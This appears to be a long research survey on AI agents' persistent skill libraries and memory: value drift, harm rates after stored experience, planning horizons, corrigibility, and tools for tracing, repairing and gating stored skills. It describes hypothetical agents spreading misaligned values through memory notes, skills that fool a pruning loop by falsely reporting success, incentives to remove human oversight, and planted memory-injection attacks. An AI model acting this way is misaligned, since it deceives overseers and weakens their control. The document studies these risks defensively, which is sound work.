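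Herd thinks developers would struggle to block this kind of learning because it is hard to separate from the useful kind. An agent could store a skill for hiding its actions alongside one for filing reports. He also suggests that an agent reflecting on its beliefs might gradually make them more consistent, though he finds it hard to predict whether the result would be better or worse. His evidence is anecdotal, such as chatbots that come to claim self-awareness over long conversations. He calls for experiments, which he says researchers could already run in simulated environments.

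*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a more specific threat. In its hypothetical example, an AI system dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Most instances of the system do little about this, but occasionally one leaves a note in long-term memory to make later instances care more. Over many episodes, a rare attitude could become common and strong enough for the system to act against its developer.

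Some values may be more likely to spread than others, because an instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on, while one that cares only about its current task does not. Developers could miss the problem in tests before release, when such values would still be rare or absent. Redwood Research counts shared code among the possible forms of long-term memory, so a skill library could also spread these values. But it calls the risk speculative and says it has seen no clear examples.

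### Which parts of the argument have evidence?

Good evidence supports the claim that text stored in a skill library can change an agent's behaviour without any change to its weights. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, only the library carried over between tasks, and agents that had it did harm that they almost never did without it. However, those libraries contained unsafe instructions, so the agents may simply have been following them.

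Harmless experience may also make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, using Agent Workflow Memory, the 2024 system that stores routines as text. Agents built up routines from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. Harm rates rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test of harmful requests for web agents, GPT-4o's harm rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 per cent.

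These routines are written skills, so the result applies at least to text libraries. It doesn't show that code libraries have the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a memory system that keeps adding entries as the agent works. To check whether the longer prompt caused the effect, they replaced the stored experience with extra general instructions of the same length. The table gives harm rates on BrowserART as percentages.

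| Model | No experience | With stored experience | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer prompt had little effect, so the content of the experience must explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the stored entries gave general steps for completing a task, or steps that were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting a fire. The entries rarely included guidance on when to refuse. When the stored experience included refusals of harmful requests, the agents did less harm but also refused more harmless requests.

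Part of the increase may still come from competence, because a measure that counts completed harmful tasks will rise when an agent gets better at tasks in general. In a minority of cases, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This was the main cause in 39 per cent of the cases examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household benchmark.

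This result is compatible with the low harm rate that Mao and colleagues found after harmless experience, because their final tasks were ordinary requests, while Zhao and colleagues gave agents harmful ones. An agent might do ordinary work safely and still have become more willing to carry out a harmful request.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that distilled strategies from software repairs over three rounds. The share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the stored strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent. These strategies are also close to written skills, but the test covered only one model.

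Evidence that small changes build up over many episodes comes mainly from other kinds of memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until it gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of sound and misleading records of past workflows and added each new response to the memory. Over three rounds, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 82 to 92 per cent. This test shows how agents use a contaminated memory, but not how often a memory becomes contaminated by itself, because Xie and colleagues planted the misleading records.

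Stored changes can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own files, including the one that sets their basic behaviour. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten behaviour file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. All four fell for the attacks on one to six fewer pages. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the site's many discussions of security, which the agents seem to have absorbed.

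None of these experiments shows that an agent's values changed in Herd's sense. An agent may refuse less often because its prompt is full of examples of finishing the job, even if its aims are the same. Better evidence would be a stored entry that changed the agent's choices on matters the entry doesn't mention. For instance, if an agent saved the conclusion that AI systems count as people, researchers could check whether it then weighed AI systems' interests in unrelated work.

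There is even less evidence for deliberate spreading as Redwood Research describes it. The closest case is the DeepMind agent that saved its shortcut for future runs. It passed on a technique, and neither Clark nor The Next Web reports that it tried to give later agents a new goal.

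## Does an accumulated library turn short-horizon agents into a long-horizon one?

A series of short episodes could behave like one long-running agent even if no stored file contains a goal. A library can lengthen the task horizon, because the series can complete more work even though each episode handles only its own job. It lengthens the goal horizon only if something in the system, such as an agent, a training process or a clean-up program, responds to results that arrive many episodes later.

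### How far twenty calls can reach

Suppose the harness allows an agent 20 calls per episode. If the agent has only basic actions, such as reading a file or running one command, it can take 20 of them. Suppose it also has a library with three layers of skills, where each first-layer skill wraps ten basic actions and each higher-layer skill wraps ten calls to the layer below. One third-layer skill then runs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 basic actions, so 20 calls can run 20,000. In general, if there are k layers and each skill wraps b calls, n calls to the top layer run n × bᵏ basic actions.

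Somebody has to write those layers first. If a third-layer skill calls ten different skills, and each of those calls ten others, the library needs 111 functions. If each layer instead repeats one skill ten times, the library needs only three. But repetition adds little to the task horizon, because METR doesn't count a repeated short task as a long one.

Reliability limits the agent's reach much more. If each call succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all 20 succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At METR's standard of 50 per cent success, this agent manages 13 calls, or 13,000 basic actions. To finish all 20 calls nine times out of ten, each call would need to succeed 99.5 per cent of the time.

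Even 95 per cent reliability is demanding for a third-layer skill, since it allows only one fatal error in about 19,500 basic actions. If each basic action succeeded 95 per cent of the time and nothing repaired the failures, a first-layer skill would work about 60 per cent of the time and a second-layer skill 0.6 per cent. High layers are therefore usable only if the lower ones are nearly perfect or can recover from mistakes. If every third-layer skill could detect its own failure and try once more, its reliability would rise from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance that all 20 calls succeed would be 95 per cent. Retrying works only when a failed attempt does no damage. For example, running an import twice could post the same invoices twice.

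The arithmetic also assumes that the skills are code. A program carries out its ten steps without further input from the model, but an agent following written instructions still has to make each call itself. Written skills can help an agent avoid dead ends even when they don't combine several calls into one.

Measured savings are far below ten to one. SAGE's library saved about a quarter of the steps, and Agent Skill Induction saved less. Both libraries were small, and nobody has shown that several more layers would bring the savings near the figures in the example.

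### One task across many contexts

Persistent files can also lengthen execution without wrapping any calls, by letting a new context continue where an old one stopped. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *InfiAgent*, built an agent that treats its files as the official record of a task. If Fₜ is the set of files at step t and aₜ is the action, then

Fₜ₊₁ = T(Fₜ, aₜ)

where T stands for the changes that the action makes to the files. At every step, the harness builds a fresh context from a snapshot of the files and the last ten actions, so the context stays about the same size however long the task runs.

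Yu and colleagues gave the agent a list of 80 academic papers to read, summarise and score for relevance, a task that takes hundreds of steps. They then replaced the files with a compressed history in the prompt. The table gives the average number of papers covered.

| Model | With files | With compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 | 27.7 |

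A paper counted as covered if its summary said at least one thing about the content beyond the title, so the test measured persistence more than quality. The gap is still very large. These files hold progress on one task rather than reusable skills, but they show how much of an agent's ability to keep working on a long task can come from outside the model.

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, asked an agent to reproduce a published result about training models by reinforcement learning. It worked for ten days while a person checked in once a day. A timer repeatedly started the main agent, which read its files, decided what to do next, handed work to other agents, updated the files and stopped. The main agent started 211 times and lost its context 47 times. It reproduced the result without any change to its weights.

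Some of what the agent wrote down changed its later work. A worker agent once stopped before the job it was watching had finished, which left a machine idle. The system then added a rule against this to every worker's instructions. When it happened again, the rule became part of the harness, which prevented workers from stopping early, and the fault did not recur. Nijkamp and colleagues attribute the system's ability to run for so long to the harness rather than the model. They call the campaign an existence proof because they ran only one.

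### Longer execution is not longer planning

An agent can cover 80 papers by repeatedly opening the next unread one, without looking more than one paper ahead, just as an agent can repair compiler errors one at a time. Similarly, with the layered skills, an agent could choose each of its 20 calls for its immediate result and still trigger 20,000 basic actions.

Standard definitions of planning depend on how far an agent looks ahead. *Agent Design Space*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, defines a finite-horizon planner as one that looks a fixed number of stages ahead, and an indefinite-horizon planner as one that looks ahead until it reaches its goal. Its example of an indefinite-horizon planner is an agent travelling to a location, which doesn't consider what it will do after it arrives. Most episodes of agent work fit that description. A good library may let an agent reach more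 distant goals, but the agent still doesn't plan beyond them.

Layered skills do reduce the computation needed to make long plans, for an agent that already makes plans. Russell (2012) explains in lecture slides that an agent makes no choices during an extended action. A planner that considers sequences of three basic actions could therefore consider sequences of three third-layer skills, covering 3,000 basic actions, with the same number of choices. This matters for designs such as Holtman's, which limit planning to N steps. Even with N fixed, the planning horizon grows with the library if N counts calls, but not if it counts basic actions or hours.

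An agent can also get its goal from a file. Nijkamp and colleagues' agent had a plan and a list of decisions from the person in charge, and it read them each time it woke. Before one important comparison, a reviewing agent found that a model could pass the planned test tasks without solving them, so the system rebuilt the tasks to protect a later result. The goal came from a person, and the files kept it available across resets. Even a myopic agent could take part in such a project, since each episode's assignment is to advance the plan. A file of instructions for importing invoices wouldn't have that effect.

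### A test for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more general test, which counts a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't.

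Their worked example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the move, for example over many trials, will now go left.

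The experimenter can also check the reason for the change by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese should then stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, since slipping no longer affects the cheese it gets. If it keeps adjusting, it probably cares about its position for some other reason.

The definition doesn't mention time, but an experimenter can use it to test goal horizon by changing only the effects that arrive after the episode ends. Everything inside the episode stays the same, including the check that a new skill must pass. The system also needs some way to learn about the change, such as experience over many episodes. If it then saves different skills, the experimenter can check why by deleting the library after each episode. Saving a skill would no longer have later effects, so a system that had adapted for the sake of those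 effects should stop doing so.

### Four libraries and one change

Suppose an agent imports invoice files from many suppliers and saves ten scripts a month, eight that find columns by position and two that find them by heading. The suppliers might never reorder their columns, or they might do so at the end of every quarter, breaking every script that goes by position. In either case, both kinds of script pass their check on the day the agent writes them.

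The table shows which scripts would remain after a year. Kenton and colleagues did not apply their test to skill libraries, so the set-ups, numbers and verdicts come from this reference's own reasoning.

| Set-up | Columns never change | Columns change every quarter | Does the system respond to distant effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records nobody reads | 96 by position, 24 by heading | 96 by position, 24 by heading | No |
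| Library filled under a fixed curriculum | 96 by position, 24 by heading | 96 by position, 24 by heading | No, unless the people who set the curriculum count as part of it |
| Library pruned by an outer loop on later success | 96 by position, 24 by heading | 24 by heading | Yes, if the loop counts as part of it; single episodes do not |
| Writer trained on later reuse | 96 by position, 24 by heading | up to 120 by heading | Yes, if the training counts as part of it; the finished writer may not |

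No later episode loads the AI Village's records. Files like these have no later effects through the library, so changing what they would do if loaded makes no difference. They also don't lengthen the task horizon.

In a fixed curriculum, people choose the tasks and the check in advance, and the agent saves every script that passes. Later episodes use these scripts, so the series can complete longer jobs. When a script breaks, the current episode may write a replacement to finish its own import, but eight times out of ten the replacement also relies on position. Voyager is similar, though its curriculum adjusts each task to the character's situation while keeping the same goal and rules.

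An outer loop reviews the library each quarter and deletes the scripts that have failed. Of the ten scripts written each month, eight find columns by position and fail when the columns change, so the loop deletes 24 per quarter. At the end of the year, only the 24 scripts that find columns by heading remain. The library and the loop together have adapted, but the writing agent has not improved, since it still writes eight out of ten scripts by position.

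The loop's scoring rule sets the goal horizon here. If the loop scored each script only on its first month of use, it would keep scripts written in the first two months of each quarter, because they would fail only after their review. A person can find this limit by reading the loop's code, which is much easier than finding a goal in a model's weights. However, the loop responds only after a failure, and in this example it does nothing to prevent the next one.

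The archiving rules in OpenClaw and Hermes depend on later use and only indirectly on later success. SkillOps is closer to the set-up in the table because its rules repair or retire failing skills.

**Training on later reuse.** SAGE and SkillRise use this kind of training. If the columns changed between the tasks in a training series, scripts that find columns by position would earn less reward, and training would teach the model to find them by heading. The trained model would then write scripts that hold up without any having to fail first. The table assumes that this training ended before the year began.

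The trained writer might still fail the test. Kenton and colleagues regard the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt to changes. If suppliers started renaming their headings, the trained writer would presumably keep using headings.

This verdict is less clear for language models because they can easily be told about a change, as Kenton and colleagues note people can. A frozen model might write a different script if a user mentioned that the columns would move next month. This applies to the writers in all four set-ups, so the table's verdicts assume that nobody tells them. A different script also wouldn't show whether the model cared about later episodes or only about the user.

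### Which parts count as the system?

The verdicts depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables and the level of detail may affect whether their test finds an agent at all. In one of their examples, a reinforcement learning system has a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which follows the critic's advice. Described in detail, these are two agents with different aims. The critic's aim is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get a high rating from the critic. In a coarser description, they form one agent that tries to influence the world to get reward.

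Both descriptions are accurate, but examining only part of a system can be misleading. Modelling the critic as the only agent and leaving out the actor suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world, a conclusion Kenton and colleagues reject. A pruned library invites a similar mistake. The writing agent is trying to finish today's import, and the loop only compares numbers. An inspector who examined them separately would find nothing aimed at next quarter, even though together they favour scripts that will work then.

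A boundary can also be too wide. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. By that reasoning, the library filled under a fixed curriculum also qualifies, because the people in charge would presumably rewrite a curriculum that led to useless scripts. Almost any product with attentive makers would qualify too. For judging what a system might do unattended, I think it is more useful to include only the parts that run without a person's decision.

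Some researchers draw the agent's boundary around its persistent state. Nijkamp and colleagues attribute long operation to the harness, and Chen and colleagues classify systems by whether they extend operation within one context, within one task through the harness, or across tasks. On this view, an agent's files and the software that reads them make it the same agent over ten days, because no single context lasts that long. This fits the evidence on the task horizon, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered almost three times as many papers with files as without. But the model also matters, since GPT-OSS-20B covered only 15 papers in its worst run with the same files. Chen and colleagues consider how to divide credit between model and harness an open problem.

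Persistent state matters less for the goal horizon. The library under a fixed curriculum persists as long as the pruned one and starts with the same scripts. They differ only in whether something changes their contents based on later results.

### Bounded services or a long-term planner?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the main argument against expecting many short-horizon agents to become one long-horizon agent. He describes very capable AI as a collection of services, including the development of new services, with agents as one kind of product among others. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he described a service as something done "in bounded time with bounded resources".

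Drexler argues that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any single objective, and that a group of agents differs in structure from one agent. A skill library fits this picture because one bounded episode can write a script, a second can test it, and a third can use it, without any of them needing a goal beyond its own job. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, a later commentary, he adds that when a task has limited time and resources, strong optimisation works against long-term investment because such investment is wasteful. A myopic agent would therefore not spend extra steps on a skill.

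Drexler argues that agent-like behaviour need not emerge, but he doesn't claim that it can't, and the report calls for further study of how to avoid it. According to the commentary, even if each service has a bounded goal, subgoals useful for almost any purpose will tend to appear in the system as a whole, through something like evolution. He calls them "tropisms", after the way a plant grows towards light without intending to, and warns that evolution among AI systems can be fast.

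The pruned library is an example of a tropism. If the loop keeps a skill when agents report success after using it, a skill with instructions to report success whenever the script runs without an error would outlast one that compares the totals and sometimes reports a failure. The library would fill up with skills that evade the loop, even though no part of the system planned this.

A shared library also weakens one of Drexler's safeguards against collusion between AI systems. He suggests that people can prevent it by having varied critics, with no memory of earlier rounds, look for flaws in each other's proposals. He considers persistent memory among language models "strictly optional". Critics that load skills from a common library have such a memory, and it may lead them all to miss the same flaws.

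In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worry about systems that plan far ahead. They argue that an advanced agent that aims to maximise its reward, and knows that people may at some point withhold it, has a strong incentive to take those people out of the loop if it can. They extend this argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that the resources for building them should be strictly controlled.

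They don't expect testing to solve the problem. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Cohen worked, explains that it is hard to find out whether a system would try to escape human control without giving it an opportunity to do so.

This argument doesn't apply to most skill libraries. The incentive Cohen and colleagues describe requires a system that predicts the loss of reward and acts beforehand. An agent that reaches 20,000 actions through layered skills may not plan beyond its next call, and a loop that deletes broken scripts doesn't predict anything. A model trained to write skills that are useful in later tasks comes closer, but SAGE and SkillRise reward results only one or two tasks ahead, and nothing suggests that these models plan better than people over any long period.

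Libraries could still make such a rule harder to apply. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) supports Cohen and colleagues' argument but adds that future agents may change continually. For example, an agent might plan a task once, then update part of itself so that it can do similar tasks without planning, which would blur the line between training and use. A skill library can have the same effect by changing files instead of weights. A regulator who examined only the trained model might therefore classify it as a short-horizon agent, even though the model, its library and an outer loop together respond to results months away.

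### A company whose staff keep leaving

One objection is that this structure is not new. An accounts department in which no clerk stays longer than three months could keep the books for decades if each clerk learned the job from a manual and perhaps improved a page before leaving. People don't conclude that the manual makes the clerks one long-lived agent, and they manage such companies with ordinary rules.

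A company can be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, since their own example is a firm that changes its prices. A firm can meet the definition even if none of its clerks would, so high turnover doesn't count against treating a library system the same way. The firm meets it because its owners and managers look at results over years and change the manual, the prices or the staff in response. The manual itself doesn't explain why the firm qualifies. If nobody read it, it would be like the records in the AI Village, and if nobody ever corrected it, the department would repeat the same mistakes for decades. A library system qualifies when an outer loop or a training process reviews results and makes changes as the owners and managers do.

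The comparison is less reassuring about control. Owners and managers are people whom others can question and hold responsible, and they can usually explain why they changed a procedure. An outer loop may be a scoring rule that nobody has looked at since it was written. Clerks also differ, so some would probably notice that looking up columns by position is fragile. Episodes that run on the same model tend to share its habits, including bad ones like this.

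Agent episodes also follow one another much faster than clerks do. A manual passed to a new clerk every three months has four authors a year, while an agent that runs 20 episodes a day has 7,300 chances a year to change its library. People therefore have much less time to catch a bad rule before later episodes build on it.

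## What becomes of the library when an agent is stopped, replaced or corrected?

Someone who catches a bad rule still has to remove it from the system. The rule may survive even if they end the episode, change the model or delete the library.

Ending an episode discards only the agent's working context. Its saved files remain, and so do the effects of its actions outside the harness, such as entries posted to the accounts. A timer can then start another episode that loads the same skill. Stopping the series therefore also requires switching off the timer, and freezing the library requires switching off the outer loop.

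Replacing the model removes the habits in its weights, but the old model may already have written them into the library. A new model that prefers to find columns by heading would still load old scripts that find them by position. The change can also make good skills work less well, because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) cites a 15 per cent drop in task performance from mismatched models alone. As a precaution, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) suggests keeping some representative tasks and rerunning them whenever a skill or the set-up changes.

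Deleting the library removes the stored procedures, but other agents may have copies, and summaries or cached results may repeat their contents. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) shows, in experiments on stored facts, that a model can recover deleted information from material that an agent derived from that information earlier. If developers trained the model on tasks that used the library, its weights may also encode some of the routines, as Lu and colleagues believe happened with SkillRise. The same model, given the same files, may also write the same bad skill again.

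### An error that lasts from March to September

Suppose that in March an agent writes `read_invoices`, a script that turns a supplier's file into a table of dates, accounts and amounts. The file has one column of amounts with sales tax and one without. The table should contain the amounts without tax, but the script reads the column with tax. Its check compares the sum of the amounts with the total on the file's last line, which also includes tax, so the script passes.

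In April, the agent writes `monthly_costs`, which calls `read_invoices` and adds up spending by department. In May, it writes `budget_warning`, which also calls `read_invoices` and compares spending with the budget. Because the tax rate is 20 per cent, spending always looks 20 per cent too high, so the agent adds a rule that multiplies the budget by 1.2 before comparing. The firm replaces the model in June, and the new model uses all three skills. In early September, before that month's import, an accountant notices the mistake. If the true cost is 10,000 a month, the six imports have overstated costs by 12,000 in total.

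The obvious repair, switching `read_invoices` to the right column, corrects `monthly_costs` but breaks `budget_warning`. A department that spends 11,500 against a budget of 10,000 used to appear as 13,800 against 12,000 and trigger a warning. After the repair, it appears as 11,500 against 12,000 and triggers no warning.

| What to trace | What to withdraw | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| `read_invoices`, its old versions and copies in other libraries | All of them | The corrected script, on a file whose total before tax a person has confirmed |
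| `monthly_costs` | The skill, until the corrected script is back | Its results for March to August |
| `budget_warning` | The skill, until someone removes the factor of 1.2 | One department over its budget and one within it |
| Summaries and cached results since March | Any that contain the wrong amounts | The recalculated figures |
| Accounting entries and reports since March | Nothing in the library can undo these, so a person has to correct them | Totals against the supplier's statements |

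The retests should use the new model, since the skills passed their original tests with the old one. The agent's reason for choosing the column was lost with its context in March, long before the firm changed models. Li describes an editable skill record that includes evidence of how the skill passed its test. With such a record, the accountant would at least have known that nobody had checked the amounts before tax.

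### Tracing what a bad skill has touched

A text search would find both skills that call `read_invoices`. It wouldn't find a note saying that departments usually overspend by 20 per cent, although that note would be based on the same error. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, trace such links with a graph, where an arrow from one stored item to another means that the agent used the first to produce the second. When an item turns out to be wrong, their system withdraws everything the arrows lead to before it repairs anything. It then builds replacements and tests them. An item returns to service only if it passes and every repaired item it depends on has also passed.

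The system gives each possible repair a value w and a cost c, then chooses the set with the highest total of w − λc, where λ sets how much cost matters. Zhao and colleagues use λ = 0.3. If repairing `monthly_costs` has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, it scores 2.4, so the system repairs it. If repairing `budget_warning` has a value of 2 and a cost of 10, it scores −1, so that skill stays out of service.

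Zhao and colleagues compared this method with six existing memory systems on two benchmarks. After a deletion, a correction or a change of interface, those systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design, because it withdraws everything on the list and the experiment assumes that the list is complete. The share of items it returned to use is more informative. On the tool-use benchmark, it returned fewer than half of the repairable items (45.1 per cent after a correction and 22.4 per cent after a deletion). Attempting every possible repair would have returned only slightly more (48.8 and 24.6 per cent) and used about 1.7 times the resources.

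Complete dependency records are hard to get. Ordinary software packages declare what they depend on, but skills have no formal way to do so, according to *Towards an Agent Operating System*. An agent also opens a skill's reference files only when it needs them, so the full set of dependencies may not exist yet when the agent activates the skill. Summarising makes tracing harder still. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a summary that drops details also destroys the links back to its sources. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each run, which skill versions were relevant and how they depended on one another. With such records, the accountant could list every run that used the faulty script, but would still have to work out where the factor of 1.2 came from.

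Finding an outdated item doesn't guarantee a correct replacement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, tested the two steps separately on values that an assistant derives from someone's records, such as a list of important contacts under that person's own definition. Let m be the share of changed items that the system misses, r the share of re-derived items that it gets right, and a the share of missed items that are right anyway. The share of correct answers is then

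(1 − m)r + ma

When definitions changed, a memory that detected none of the changes got 7.5 per cent of the affected values right. One that detected nearly all of them and asked a model to work out the values again got 6.7 per cent. None of the four open models in the study worked out more than 25 per cent of such values correctly, while exact recalculation got at least 91 per cent right. Having the model write a program to calculate the values closed most of the gap. This also favours code in the invoice example, because rerunning a corrected `monthly_costs` on the old files would be more reliable than asking a model to rewrite the old summaries.

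Detecting outdated items also involves a trade-off. When Xu and colleagues tracked only records the model had cited, the system missed records that became relevant later. When they tracked every source, it marked more than 99 per cent of the unchanged items as outdated too.

### Does a saved file have to be correctable?

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. They also require it to preserve people's ability to do this "even as the system creates new subsystems or self-modifies", so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

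Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Its designers want it to have no preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button, so after a press they compensate it to give it the value it would have expected without one. Suppose software that ignores the button is worth 100 to the agent, and software that halts the machines is worth 99.99 because the halting code takes a little time to write. By the separate measure that applies after a press, ignoring the button is worth −1,000 and halting safely 0.

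The compensation is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 for the first kind of software and 99.99 − 0 = 99.99 for the second. The agent therefore ends up with 100 or 99.99 whether or not the button is pressed, so it chooses the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent compensated this way makes the same choice however small the saving and however great the harm.

Read strictly, the condition on new agents doesn't apply to a skill file, which isn't an agent and has no behaviour to halt while it sits on a disk. The file becomes part of an agent when a later episode loads it, and that combination of model, harness and skill has to stop on command. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* comes closer to this case with a formal model in which an agent can start new processes from source code, weights or a prompt, and every process it starts must obey shutdown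 in all later rounds. A skill resembles the source code or the prompt, but the harness, not the agent that wrote the skill, starts the later episode, perhaps months after the writing episode ended.

For libraries, the condition therefore makes most sense when applied to the writer and the harness together. The writer should leave files that people can find, read, trace and remove, with nothing in them that interferes with a stop, such as an instruction to restart a job whenever it ends. The harness should apply the current stop command and rules to every episode, whatever skills it loads. Soares and colleagues do not settle how many resources an agent should devote to staying correctable. They reject "at all costs" because an agent might waste large resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

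### One episode at a time

A myopic agent, which considers only its current episode, has little reason to resist a stop for the sake of later work, and people can intervene between episodes. A library doesn't remove either benefit, but it can carry an error into later episodes. The mistake in `read_invoices` lasted six months, although the agent never needed to look beyond its current task.

The limit can even make correction harder, because a myopic agent has no more reason to write version notes or dependency lists than to write skills for later episodes. Like the agent that writes the machinery software, it wouldn't make even a small sacrifice to keep its product correctable. Unless its developers ask for these records or reward it for keeping them, the harness has to keep them automatically.

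A one-episode limit also seems to make an agent easier to test. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever break the corrigibility conditions. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible in the same formal model, though Nayebi doesn't present this as a ready-made solution for current language models. When the agent has a library, a check of one episode covers less than it appears to. For example, a test of the March episode wouldn't cover a July episode in which a different model loads the March script alongside two newer skills.

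### Approval at a gate

A person or a model can approve a skill before it enters the library, as in Gemini CLI's inbox, or before an agent uses it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the second approach to agents' stored memory in general. It treats web pages, tool outputs and other outside material as untrusted. One model can search the untrusted store but can't use any tools. The agent that does the work sees only opaque labels for what the search finds until a person or a model approves the content. The approver sees the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction.

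Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design, and a proof-checking program has verified the core of the single-user version:

- A sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages, receives only values that the user typed or that the gate approved for that tool.
- If two runs start alike, have the same user input and show the approver the same things, and the approver decides the same way, the agent behaves identically in both. Any other differences in the untrusted store have no effect.

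The proofs assume that the system labels sources correctly, keeps stored items unchanged and displays them accurately. They also treat any approved value as trusted, whether or not it is true. An approver who saw `read_invoices` and its matching totals would probably have approved it, and the security scans that Shao and colleagues proposed would have found nothing wrong. Each approval covers one exact value and one tool but has no limit on time or purpose, so an agent could later reuse the value where it doesn't belong.

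The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant a hidden instruction in one session and trigger it in a later one. The table gives a usefulness score out of 100, with the percentage of successful attacks in brackets. The score combines seven abilities and falls to zero if the agent lacks any of them, so all four models scored zero without memory.

| Model | Ordinary searchable memory | PerMIT, approving everything | PerMIT, with the model as approver |
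|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 (0) | 96 (0) | 90 (0) |
| GLM-5 | 67 (10) | 91 (10) | 87 (0) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54 (80) | 90 (10) | 89 (0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 (20) | 86 (0) | 79 (0) |

PerMIT also searches memory differently, which probably explains why three models did better with it than with ordinary memory. The two PerMIT columns use the same search, so the difference between them is the loss caused by the approver's mistakes. That loss was one to seven points when the model checked its own requests, but it reached 40 points for Kimi K2.5 when a small, cheap model was the approver. The attacks were not tailored to the approvers, so an attacker who studied a particular approver might do better.

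Repeated approvals would soon become tedious in a shared library, so PerMIT counts them. In the experiment with communities of agents, an entry with ten approvals became available to everyone without further checks. A valid rejection freezes the count and refers the entry to a panel of up to 31 later users, who can clear it with 20 votes or remove it with 12. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing approvals saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38 per cent.

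Counting approvals works well only if the approvers make different mistakes. If seven approvers each independently miss a bad entry with probability 0.2, all seven miss it with probability 0.2⁷, or about 0.00001. If they run on one model and share its blind spots, the probability could be as high as 0.2. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated mistakes raise the risk, and recommend drawing approvers from different models and users.

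Their live test didn't follow this advice. Up to 90 agents, all from one model family, built a shared store of knowledge about telecom support tasks without human help. None of 12 planted malicious entries reached the trusted level. New agents with access to the largest stores scored 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.65 without a store, and 0.89 with Kimi K2.5, compared with 0.79. GLM-5 scored 0.96 without the store, and its gain of 0.01 could be due to chance. The test shows that a gated library can still be useful, but planted attacks are easier to recognise than an honest mistake like the wrong tax column.

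### Old versions, expiry dates and locked libraries

A version history lets someone undo a change, but `read_invoices` was wrong from its first version, so there is no good version to restore. Restoring the whole library to its February state would remove the error along with every good skill added since then. A lockfile, a list that fixes the exact version of every skill in an installation, is a more precise tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes lockfiles so that people can rebuild the same set later. The accountant could use one to recreate the August library and reproduce the error.

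Keeping a record of withdrawn skills also helps. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a library in which every change goes through an auditable process and a skill can be marked as degraded, deprecated or archived. In SkillOps, by contrast, retiring a skill also removes its links to other skills, which could make it harder to trace what once depended on it.

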